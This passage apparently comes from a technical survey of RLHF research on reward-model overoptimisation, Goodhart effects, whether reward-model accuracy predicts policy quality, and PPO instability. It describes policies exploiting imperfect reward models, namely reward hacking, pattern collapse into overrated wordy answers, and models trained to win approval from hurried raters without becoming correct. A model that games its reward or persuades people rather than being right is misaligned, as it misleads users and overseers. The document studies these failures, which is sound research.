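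The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but the gold reward of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, so the result is weak evidence about much larger policies.

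PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. A policy can change in ways that add to its KL divergence without affecting either the gold or the proxy reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, which agrees with Stiennon and colleagues' results from human judgements. PPO also reached a higher peak gold reward. A safe KL divergence for one method is therefore a poor guide to a safe one for the other.

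The effect also varies a lot between prompts, which the averages don't show. For one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 gave the right answer, a sponge. Best-of-100 gave a tornado, which the proxy scored higher and the gold reward model much lower. Best-of-30,000 gave a pothole, which the gold reward model scored at 0.55, above the sponge's 0.48. Most people would rank the sponge higher, so the "gold" curve only approximates human judgement.

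### What the KL penalty changes

Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty. In a separate set, they varied the penalty's weight and found that the gold reward depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. A penalised run settled at a smaller divergence, but an unpenalised run stopped at that divergence reached the same gold reward. In their setting, the penalty therefore had the same effect on quality as stopping early. It raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence without raising the gold reward, so the gap between the two widened.

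The exact solution to the penalised objective makes this result less surprising. That solution is the policy with the most proxy reward for its KL divergence, which may not be the policy with the most gold reward. However, Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be especially sensitive to PPO's settings, and they mostly used the defaults. Separately, the penalty may help keep PPO stable.

Bai and colleagues gave the KL penalty a weight of only 0.001. The KL divergence in their runs was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1, and they suspected it was unnecessary. Whether they use a penalty or stop early, developers still need a separate way to find where quality peaks.

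In theory, a KL penalty can fail much more severely. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at almost no KL divergence while its true quality is no better than the reference model's. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

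Suppose the reference model writes a response scoring above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, so that responses above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion. A new policy that writes such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise matches the reference model, raises average reward by at least 10 points with a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats. If it instead writes responses above 100,000 once in 10,000 times, average reward rises by at least as much, but the divergence is only 0.002 nats. The KL penalty becomes negligible while the reward gain remains, even though nearly all the policy's responses are unchanged and the rest may be worthless. If the probability of scoring above $t$ fell like $e^{-t}$, either policy would have a divergence of about 10 nats.

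The proof shows that such policies exist, but it does not show that PPO would find them, because PPO would never sample a response with a probability of one in a quadrillion. The problem also cannot occur if the reward has an upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues then checked two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 responses from a chat model were roughly normally distributed, and so light-tailed, although it was unclear whether the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on random tokens were light-tailed too. They also searched for high-scoring nonsense with a method designed to break safety training. The best text they found scored only 1.9 points above the chat model's average. It was so improbable that a policy writing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise its average score by only about 0.02. They couldn't search every possible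 text, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Still, heavy tails are probably not the usual explanation for overoptimisation.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Gao and colleagues also show that independent, normally distributed errors only slow the rise in quality, so if heavy tails do not cause the decline, it needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues similarly prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent, and true quality has no upper limit, true quality grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens.

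So the errors must depend on the kind of response. Suppose 90% of a model's responses are ordinary, and their reward model scores equal their true quality and are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 10% are padded with filler. Their true quality is always −1, but the reward model's errors spread their scores around 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose we then keep only the responses that score above some threshold.

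| Threshold | Share of kept responses that are padded | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | −0.10 |
| 0 | 10% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 18% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 44% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 85% | −0.34 |

Quality falls here even though no score has a heavy tail. The padded responses are worse and their scores vary more, so they come to dominate the top of the ranking. In a random sample, a developer would find nine ordinary responses for every padded one and might consider the reward model quite good.

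Kwa and colleagues attribute the decline in Gao's experiments to this kind of dependence. Gao and colleagues suggest a related cause, distribution shift, for example when a reward model keeps rewarding extra length after the extra length has stopped helping. Neither group tested its explanation directly.

### Whether a decline is inevitable

Optimising against an imperfect reward model doesn't always reduce quality. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. This proxy gives every response the wrong value but ranks them all correctly, so more best-of-n optimisation can only help.

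In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study best-of-$n$ and similar sampling methods. They prove that expected true quality changes direction at most once as $n$ grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the rise and fall "inevitable" in the abstract, but their theorem also allows quality to keep rising.

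The theorem is also too strong as stated, because it does not hold for every bounded true reward. Suppose the reference model's responses are ranked by proxy score, and true quality is 1 for the bottom half, 0 from there to the 99th percentile, 1 from there to the 99.99th, and 0 above that. Expected quality under best-of-n sampling is then 0.51 at $n = 1$, 0.10 at $n = 10$, 0.90 at $n = 1{,}000$ and almost 0 at $n = 100{,}000$, so it changes direction more than once. For best-of-n, the theorem does hold if average true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. This condition may be common, but a developer who stops optimising at the first drop in quality is assuming that it holds.

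Khalaf and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding the best $n$. It needs both the proxy and true rewards for a set of responses, so someone still has to measure true quality.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) seems to point the other way. It defines a proxy as unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and shows that across all possible policies this almost never holds unless one of the two rewards is constant. Proxies equivalent to the true reward, like Wahi's, are a trivial exception. Even a proxy that ranks every response correctly can be hackable. Suppose three responses have proxy rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and true rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. A policy that always writes the middle response has an expected proxy reward of 0.5 and an expected true reward of 0.6. If it switches to writing the best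 response 51% of the time and the worst 49%, its expected proxy reward rises to 0.51 and its expected true reward falls to 0.51.

The two results are compatible because Skalse and colleagues consider every possible change to a policy, while best-of-n makes only particular ones. With these three responses, best-of-n would shift probability towards the best one and never lower quality. Whether quality falls therefore depends on which changes the optimiser makes as well as on the reward model's errors.

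### How much optimisation a dataset can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ nats on the KL divergence, they prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

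$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Their model assumes a large stock of possible responses whose true rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random share $p$ of these responses relevant.

The part with $M$ comes from counting. A dataset of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses and gives no information about the others. On average, no more than $2pM$ of these responses are relevant to a given prompt. Even if their rewards were known exactly, a policy could do no better than produce the best one, and the best of $N$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean.

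The part with $K$ limits how selective the policy can be. A reference model that chose without regard to reward would get the mean reward on average. Best-of-n needs about $K$ nats to pick the best of $e^K$ draws, which has a reward about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ above the mean. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can gain more than this within the same limit.

They also show that a policy can come close to the bound. Comparing every pair among $\sqrt{2M}$ responses uses about $M$ comparisons and ranks them all. Choosing the best relevant response then gives a gain of the same form as the bound, with $\sqrt{2M}$ in place of $2M$. The logarithm of a square root is half the logarithm, so for large datasets the gain is within a factor of about 1.4 of the limit. Noisy annotations don't change the form of the result.

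If the law is right, ten times as many comparisons allows only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 11%.

The law explains why improvement stops but not why quality falls. It assumes that the proxy reward for each response is the best possible estimate of its true reward given the data. Expected proxy reward and expected true reward are then equal for every policy, so moving the policy too far would bring no further improvement but wouldn't reduce quality. Real reward models make worse use of their data, and the law doesn't predict how steeply quality falls as a result.

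To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ achieved on 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192. They fitted four growth curves with two free parameters each to the results. For the smallest proxy, the share of variation that each curve explained ($R^2$) was as follows.

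| Gain grows with | $R^2$, exact annotations | $R^2$, noisy annotations |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| $M$ | 0.571 | 0.537 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but for this proxy it can't distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. With the two larger proxies and exact annotations, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better. Each fit used only ten reward models. The true rewards weren't exactly normally distributed, so the law may not depend heavily on that assumption.

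The two larger limits of the test are that the annotators were simulated, as in Gao's work, and that nobody trained a policy. Aouad and colleagues used only best-of-n and a reweighting of a fixed set of sampled responses according to the formula for the optimal policy. PPO can gradually make a response common even if it would never appear among 8,192 samples from the reference model, and a reward model is most likely to be wrong about such responses. The fits also tested only how the peak depends on $M$, not whether the best KL divergence grows with $\log M$, as it should according to the theory.

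### What nobody has measured with people

None of these studies fits a formula to human judgements. Stiennon and colleagues plotted human preference only for short summaries and one early reward model. Bai and colleagues' annotators compared snapshots of a chatbot that its developers were still trying to improve, not one they had deliberately over-optimised. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ for real annotators are therefore unknown, and so is the KL divergence at which a current chatbot's quality would peak.

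Locating the peak with human judgements is expensive because the curve of quality against optimisation is almost flat there, so neighbouring policies differ very little. Distinguishing a policy that wins 60% of comparisons from one that wins 57% takes about 4,200 judgements of each by the usual statistical standards. Measuring ten points on the curve would therefore take 42,000 judgements, compared with about 65,000 in Stiennon and colleagues' entire public dataset. The result would apply only to the reward model and mix of prompts tested.

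Simulated annotators may also make the peak look too late or too early. The gold and proxy reward models are both converted language models, from the same family in Gao's experiments. If they share blind spots, the policy can exploit them without lowering the gold reward, which would make the peak look too late. The peak might look too early if the gold reward model has quirks that no person shares, because its score could then drop without any loss that matters to people.

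Human approval ratings could also fail to show where quality peaks. When Wen and colleagues trained models to persuade people with little time, approval rose but correctness barely did. A curve of quick ratings might therefore keep rising after the answers stop improving. Locating the peak would require judging each response twice, once at ordinary reading speed and once with time to check the facts. The KL divergence at which the two curves separate would show where further optimisation starts to improve how the answers look more than their quality.

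## Whether a more accurate reward model yields a better policy

Held-out accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a reward model will train a policy, although developers usually choose reward models by it, assuming that a more accurate one will train a better policy. Zheng and colleagues trained reward models on English and Chinese comparisons. Accuracy rose quickly for the first 200 steps, about a fifth of a pass through the data, and then improved much more slowly. The reward model saved at step 200 was about as accurate as the one that had finished the pass, but PPO runs that started from it gave unsatisfactory results.

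Zheng and colleagues give no figures for those runs, and their setup used the reward model both to score responses and to supply the value network's starting weights. A reward model trained for only 200 steps might rank finished responses well but be a poor starting point for predicting the reward of an unfinished one. Equally accurate reward models can therefore lead to different policies, but the scores may not have caused the difference here.

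### Seventeen reward models in one PPO setup

A proper test requires training a separate policy with each of many reward models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test and introduces a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

Malik and colleagues first tested best-of-n sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained with supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, wrote 16 responses to each question in seven standard tests, and 113 reward models each selected one response per question. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their selections. The researchers deliberately used a fairly weak model because stronger ones got so many of the 16 responses right that the selection mattered less. The correlation might be lower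 for a model that people actually use.

They then trained the same Tulu model with PPO against 17 reward models and tested the policies on nine tasks. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on these tasks.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's score after PPO | Score with best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, trained on data that included the source of the PPO prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
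| The same, but with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |
| Built on a Tulu model, trained only on data from elsewhere | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |

(The last two columns cover different tasks, so they are not comparable with each other.)

The nine reward models in the top row differ by 19 points on the benchmark, but their policies differ by only 1.2 points, and the correlation between benchmark score and policy score is slightly negative (about −0.26). Past a modest level, extra accuracy made no visible difference to the policy. The correlation is about 0.72 over all 17 reward models, but about −0.72 without the three that Malik and colleagues deliberately made worse by flipping labels. A study's result can therefore depend on which reward models it includes.

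Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each reward model across several PPO settings. A careful developer would also select the best checkpoint, but this hides differences in how long a policy could be trained against each reward model before it got worse.

The most puzzling results come from the three reward models built on Llama. They scored highest on the benchmark and were the best at choosing among the Tulu model's responses, yet PPO barely improved the policy when it used them. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap. Unfamiliar training data can't be the whole explanation, because one of the three was trained on the same comparisons as most of the reward models in the top row. Tulu and Llama Instruct also come from the same pretrained model.

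Malik and colleagues attribute the failure to the mismatch between the reward model's base and the policy, but they do not establish how the mismatch causes it. They also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model, so a Llama-based reward model might push a Tulu policy towards writing like Llama. Another possibility is that the value network has the same mismatch if it starts as a copy of the reward model, whereas best-of-n has no value network. The problem with the reward models trained only on data from elsewhere is simpler, since PPO used them to score responses to kinds of prompts that were not in their training data.

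The paper recommends that developers train a new reward model instead of reusing a high-scoring one. They would start from the model that PPO will train and use the high-scoring reward model's data and settings.

### Claims that less accuracy is better

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They used PPO to train three small language models from the older T5 family to answer ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored the answers for relevance, factuality and completeness. They trained these reward models for between 2 and 5,730 steps, which gave accuracies of 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. For all three criteria, a moderately accurate reward model produced the best policy.

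Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models encourage overfitting, while moderately accurate ones give rewards better suited to the task. But the pattern changes from task to task. In the smallest model, the most successful reward model gave higher and more varied rewards for relevance, higher and less varied ones for factuality, and lower and more varied ones for completeness. The explanation would not have predicted any of these patterns, because it is loose enough to fit all three.

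Chance could also produce much of the result. If ten reward models all trained equally good policies, the most accurate one would rank first only one time in ten. The judges were three other reward models with accuracies of 70% to 78%, hardly better than the best ones tested, and no people rated the answers. The experiment is weak evidence that a more accurate reward model makes the policy worse, though it fits the flat results in the top row of Malik and colleagues' test.

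Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found a clearer case where benchmark accuracy failed to predict policy quality. They studied generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgement of two responses before naming the better one. Two of these, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following.

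A more accurate reward model may not yield a better policy if it reaches correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. For example, when someone says that a presentation went terribly, a reward model might correctly prefer the more sympathetic reply, but because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write bullet points. On one benchmark, the reasons RRM-32B wrote failed to match a reference explanation in 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Across seven reward models, ordinary accuracy correlated with the policy's results at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark, while a stricter score that also required the right reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96.

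The contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. Going by the paper's figures, ordinary accuracy has a correlation of between 0.65 and 0.81 with the results of the other six models. Another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, also wrote the reference explanations and judged what matched them. But the collapse is hard to dismiss, and the benchmark accuracies did not predict it.

### A test with real users' votes

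In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare the trained policies, which none of the studies above did. They sampled 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts and scored them with nine popular reward models. For each reward model, they paired its top response to each prompt with one from a randomly chosen rank and trained a copy of the Llama model on the pairs. They put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena for six days and collected 12,190 votes, including votes on comparisons with untrained models.

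The trained models' Elo-like ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216. The Llama model was rated 1178 before training, so four of the nine reward models produced no improvement that users could detect. One of the four was Nemotron-4-340B, by far the largest of the nine.

Frick and colleagues tried several measures on earlier Chatbot Arena votes, and a reward model's accuracy at predicting those votes forecast the ratings best. The correlation reached 0.80 when they judged each reward model mainly by the prompt categories where it did worst, perhaps because training can exploit a weakness in any one category. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings.

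With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.96, and Frick and colleagues selected it from many measures. They also trained the policies with DPO instead of PPO, and they acknowledge that the two methods may require different properties in a reward model. Their training pairs depended only on how a reward model ranked the responses, not on how far apart it scored them, whereas PPO is sensitive to the size of those gaps.

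### Why small score gaps slow training

The proof by Razin and colleagues that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy slowly is easiest to follow with two responses. Suppose a policy writes response A with probability $p$ and response B otherwise, and the reward model correctly scores A higher by $g$. Without a KL penalty, the push on the log odds of A, and the variance of the reward, are

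$$\text{push} = p(1-p)\,g, \qquad \text{variance} = p(1-p)\,g^2.$$

Both reward models rank the pair correctly, but at $p = 0.5$ the one with a gap of 1 gives a push of 0.25 and the one with a gap of 0.1 gives a push of 0.025. If the log odds grow at a rate equal to the push, raising the probability of A from 50% to 90% takes 13.3 units of time with the larger gap and 133 with the smaller one.

Now suppose there are many such prompts, and the reward model with the larger gaps ranks the responses wrongly on a fifth of them.

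| Reward model | Share of better responses at the start | After 13.3 units of time | After 133 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% accurate, gaps of 0.1 | 50% | 58% | 90% |
| 80% accurate, gaps of 1 | 50% | 74% | 80% |

The policy trained with the less accurate reward model performs better early in training and worse later. Comparing the two policies at only one point could therefore support the conclusion that a more accurate reward model helps or that it hurts.

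The push also depends on how often the policy already writes A. If it writes A only 1% of the time, a gap of 1 gives a push of just 0.01, and A takes 108 units of time to reach 50%. If every gap were equally small, a developer could multiply the scores by ten, but this doesn't help when the gaps are large on some prompts and tiny on others.

For general language models, the proof has to show that a small initial gradient does not soon become large. Razin and colleagues show that when the reward variance is low, the quantities that govern how fast the gradient can grow are also small, so the policy stays near its starting point for a long time.

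They tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with the reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of comparisons of Pythia's own (on-policy) responses and comparisons of other models' responses. They made a sixth proxy, with perfect accuracy and low variance, by shrinking the gaps between the gold reward's scores without changing their ranking.

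| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the initial policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% on-policy comparisons | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, none | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
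| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the gold reward more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one proxy raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward directly. After one pass, the rise in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the proxies' variance, −0.40 with their accuracy, and 0.94 with an average of the two.

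That negative figure is not very worrying, because the set includes the compressed reward, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. Among the five ordinary proxies, reward variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses fall together, so either could explain which proxies trained the policy well. Accuracy on other models' responses mostly rises as the other two fall. A developer who relied on accuracy on other models' responses would have chosen the proxy with no on-policy data, a type the paper describes as a poor teacher and prone to reward hacking.

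High reward variance did not guarantee a better policy either. In a second experiment, with several policies and four public reward models, the least accurate reward model had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score, but not in the gold reward. Which reward model worked best depended on the policy. These experiments used RLOO, the simpler method described earlier, and some used a related algorithm. PPO implementations that rescale the advantages in each batch might partly make up for small differences in reward.

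### Errors that help, harm or make no difference

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues classify errors by their effect on the policy during training. Scoring a bad response above the best one is harmful because the policy may learn to produce the bad response. Giving a bad but common response a middling score is less obviously harmful, but it can delay the policy's improvement even though the best response still scores higher.

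An error is usually benign if the wrong score is below the policy's average reward, because training pushes the response's probability down anyway. It is also benign if the policy almost never writes the response, provided training time is limited. The earlier invented example, in which a rare, overrated response took over the policy, assumed that optimisation had reached its end point. Shang and colleagues' guarantee covers a limited training time, and the probability it allows shrinks exponentially as that time grows. In the units of their theorem, with a score error of 1 and a tolerated change of 0.01 in the policy, the response's probability must be below about one in a million for one unit of time and about one in 20 billion for two.

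Beneficial errors keep a policy away from a mediocre response, as in the earlier example of a reward model that wrongly scored one at 0. Without such an error, the policy can get stuck on the mediocre response. In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. Suppose that, after some training, the policy writes the mediocre response 98% of the time, the best one 1% and a bad one 1%. The average reward is 0.784. By the same calculation as before, the tendency to write the mediocre response still grows at about 0.016 and the tendency to write the best one at only about 0.002, so the best response is still becoming less likely. Its probability starts to rise only when the bad response has nearly vanished. By then almost every sample is the same, so the reward variance is close to zero and progress is very slow. Shang and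 colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start.

Whether the policy gets stuck on a mediocre response depends on how that response relates to the best one. If the two are similar, learning to write the mediocre response can also make the best one more likely. If learning one makes the other less likely, the policy may never reach the best response.

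Shang and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two instructions at once, with a program checking the results. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for following either one could leave the model following only the easy one. Rewarding only complete success could teach it to follow both. But a model that never succeeds completely can't learn from that rule, and some tasks in their experiments went better with partial rewards.

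They then tried to use the theory to choose reward models better. Their "harm-aware" accuracy does not penalize a wrong ranking if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models each, with three runs per combination. They then compared the rise in gold reward with the reward models' accuracy. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the rise better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the rise stayed below 0.4, and some of the correlations in the experiment were negative. Giving less weight to responses the policy was unlikely to write did not reliably help.

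With only 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8, so the experiment can't establish that accuracy is useless. It still gives developers little reason to trust a small leaderboard lead.

### Accuracy measured close to the training run

Defenders of accuracy can reply that most of these failures come from measuring it under conditions unlike those of the training run. The results of Shang and colleagues partly support this, since accuracy on the training prompts predicted the policies' results markedly better than accuracy on RewardBench 2 did. The successful forecast by Frick and colleagues also used a test close to the training run, since the benchmark votes, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. In the PPO runs of Malik and colleagues, benchmark scores overestimated policy performance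 only for reward models that had unfamiliar prompts or a different base model from the policy.

Accuracy should also matter more in longer runs. Razin and colleagues found that when a policy is trained on a proxy for long enough, its gold reward levels off sooner than if it were trained on the gold reward itself, and sometimes falls. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically reached a given gold reward at a smaller KL divergence from the initial policy. Most of the experiments in which accuracy seemed not to matter were short, or ended before the policy had moved far.

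The reply has limits, because even on the training prompts, Shang and colleagues found only weak correlations. They measured accuracy on those prompts using a public dataset of other models' responses, so only the prompts matched the training run. The distribution of responses also changes during training, so a reward model that ranks the initial policy's responses well may still rank a later policy's responses poorly.

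### What a predictive test would have to show

A convincing test would use only reward models that a developer might seriously consider, because a few deliberately broken ones can create a strong correlation between accuracy and policy quality. It would also need more reward models. Reliably distinguishing a correlation of 0.4 from zero takes about 47, and researchers would have to train several policies with each one, using different seeds.

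Experimenters would need to vary accuracy and score gaps separately. They could compress one reward model's score gaps while keeping its rankings, as Razin and colleagues did, and corrupt another's rankings while keeping its score variance. Every value network should start from the same weights. If the 200-step reward model and the Llama-based ones then trained good policies, their earlier failures would have come from the value network rather than their scores.

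People would judge the policies at several KL divergences, since the reward model that is better for a short run may be worse for a long one. The experimenters should also fix their measure in advance and test it on policies they didn't use to design it. Correlation is only an indirect sign of success, because a developer needs to pick one good reward model, not rank them all. Shang and colleagues therefore also report the share of the best possible improvement that a developer loses by relying on the measure. If the best reward model would raise quality by 2 points and the chosen one raises it by 1.5, the loss is 25%. A useful measure would keep that loss clearly below the loss from choosing at random among reward models of decent accuracy.

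## How PPO training runs become unstable

A PPO run can collapse even when every reward is correct. A flawed reward model explains why answers get worse while their scores rise, but not why the scores themselves sometimes crash or why two runs of the same recipe produce different results. The clearest evidence of PPO's own faults comes from mathematics, where a program can check each final answer against a known solution, so a collapse can't be due to a learned reward model.

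### Pattern collapse and PPO-max

The best-known study of unstable RLHF, by Zheng and colleagues, focuses largely on a run that trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model with an ordinary version of PPO. The training curves looked healthy and the reward rose, but the model's answers did not improve.

The warning signs were longer responses, a rising KL divergence from the reference model, and falling perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about each next token. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The policy had settled into a few wordy patterns that the reward model scored too highly, which Zheng and colleagues call pattern collapse. The reward model's scores also developed a long tail.

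They then compared many changes to PPO.

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by their running standard deviation | Training followed much the same course as before |
| Normalising rewards and clipping the extremes | Training was steadier for a while, but the warning signs kept rising |
| A KL penalty with a weight of 0.05 | Training stayed stable for much longer |
| A bonus for unpredictable text | This also worked, but runs failed when one setting changed by 10% |
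| A different limit $\epsilon$ in PPO's clip | Little changed |
| Training the value network before the policy | The start of training was steadier |
| Skipping supervised fine-tuning | The model lost much of its ability to write |

PPO-max combines normalised and clipped rewards, the KL penalty and a value network trained in advance. It also limits the size of gradients, keeps few old responses, and mixes in some pretraining text. Training remained stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts that invited harmful answers, annotators preferred PPO-max's responses 62% of the time and the supervised model's 5% of the time. On requests for help, the figures were 44% and 30%. These comparisons don't show how much the changes to PPO improved the answers, because the baseline was the model before PPO rather than one trained with ordinary PPO. Zheng and colleagues say they aimed for stability more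 than final quality.

### What the KL penalty stabilises

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues doubted that they needed the KL penalty, while Zheng and colleagues found it critical. Differences between their setups may explain the disagreement. Zheng's penalty weight of 0.05 was 50 times Anthropic's, and the two teams' reward scales probably differed too. Anthropic's largest models were also several times the size of Zheng's, and larger reward models had proved harder to exploit.

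The KL penalty might steady the updates, or it might keep the policy away from responses that the reward model overrates. Experiments with checkable rewards help separate these effects. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with PPO for 800 steps without the penalty, and training stayed stable, so PPO doesn't always need it for stability. In Zheng's runs, the penalty probably helped mainly by limiting overoptimisation, which would fit Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty affects quality in the same way as stopping early.

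### Reward scale and normalisation

The spread of scores differs between reward models, so the same $\beta$ can constrain the policy by different amounts. The optimal policy depends only on reward divided by $\beta$. If one reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 2 and another's have 0.5, then $\beta = 0.05$ with the first model constrains the policy only as much as $\beta = 0.0125$ with the second. Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation makes $\beta$ comparable across the two, but it also changes the objective. For the first model, it has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

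Most implementations also normalise the advantages in each batch. This keeps updates a similar size throughout training, but it can magnify noise. If all the responses in a batch are about equally good and their advantages differ by only 0.01, mostly by chance, normalising scales those differences up to about 1.

Clipping the normalised rewards limits the influence of unusual scores. Zheng and colleagues tried several limits, including 0.3 standard deviations, at which a response 3 standard deviations above average received the same reward as one 0.3 above. This removes the incentive to seek extreme scores, which are often errors, but it also discards most of the information about how much better one response is than another. With looser limits, policies reached higher rewards late in training, but human judges did not rate them better. Zheng and colleagues also found that clipping the advantages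 and the value network's loss together could cause conflicts, and they advise against combining many such adjustments.

Even a minor adjustment to the rewards can change what the model writes. Huang and colleagues compared runs with and without reward whitening, which divides each batch's rewards by their standard deviation but keeps their average. Whitening led to shorter summaries, which GPT-3.5, acting as the judge, chose less often. This may be partly because GPT-3.5 is biased toward longer summaries.

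### A value network with a bad start

Developers often start the value network as a copy of the reward model, because both turn text into a number. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that this can make training collapse when a model writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Early in training, the model's responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The reward did not directly favor short responses, because the program that assigned it checked only the final answer.

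The reward model's training loss covers only the score at the final token, and the model tends to score unfinished text lower the earlier the text breaks off. A value network copied from the reward model therefore starts training with predictions that are too low and rise as the response continues, so nearly every token seems to improve the response.

Suppose the value network's prediction wrongly rises by 0.01 with every token of a 500-token response. At $\lambda = 0.95$, these errors add $0.01/(1-0.95)$, or 0.20, to the advantage of an early token, but only about 0.01 to that of a token at the very end. Early tokens therefore receive up to 20 times as much undeserved credit, regardless of their content. Yuan and colleagues found a strong link between a token's position and its advantage, and they blame it for the shrinking responses. When they trained the value network on responses from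 a frozen policy before starting PPO, response length no longer collapsed.

They also changed how the value network learns from the final reward. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the direct effect of that reward shrinks to 0.6% after 100 tokens and to almost zero after 1,000. They therefore set $\lambda$ to 1 when training the value network but kept it below 1 when updating the policy, where reducing noise matters more.

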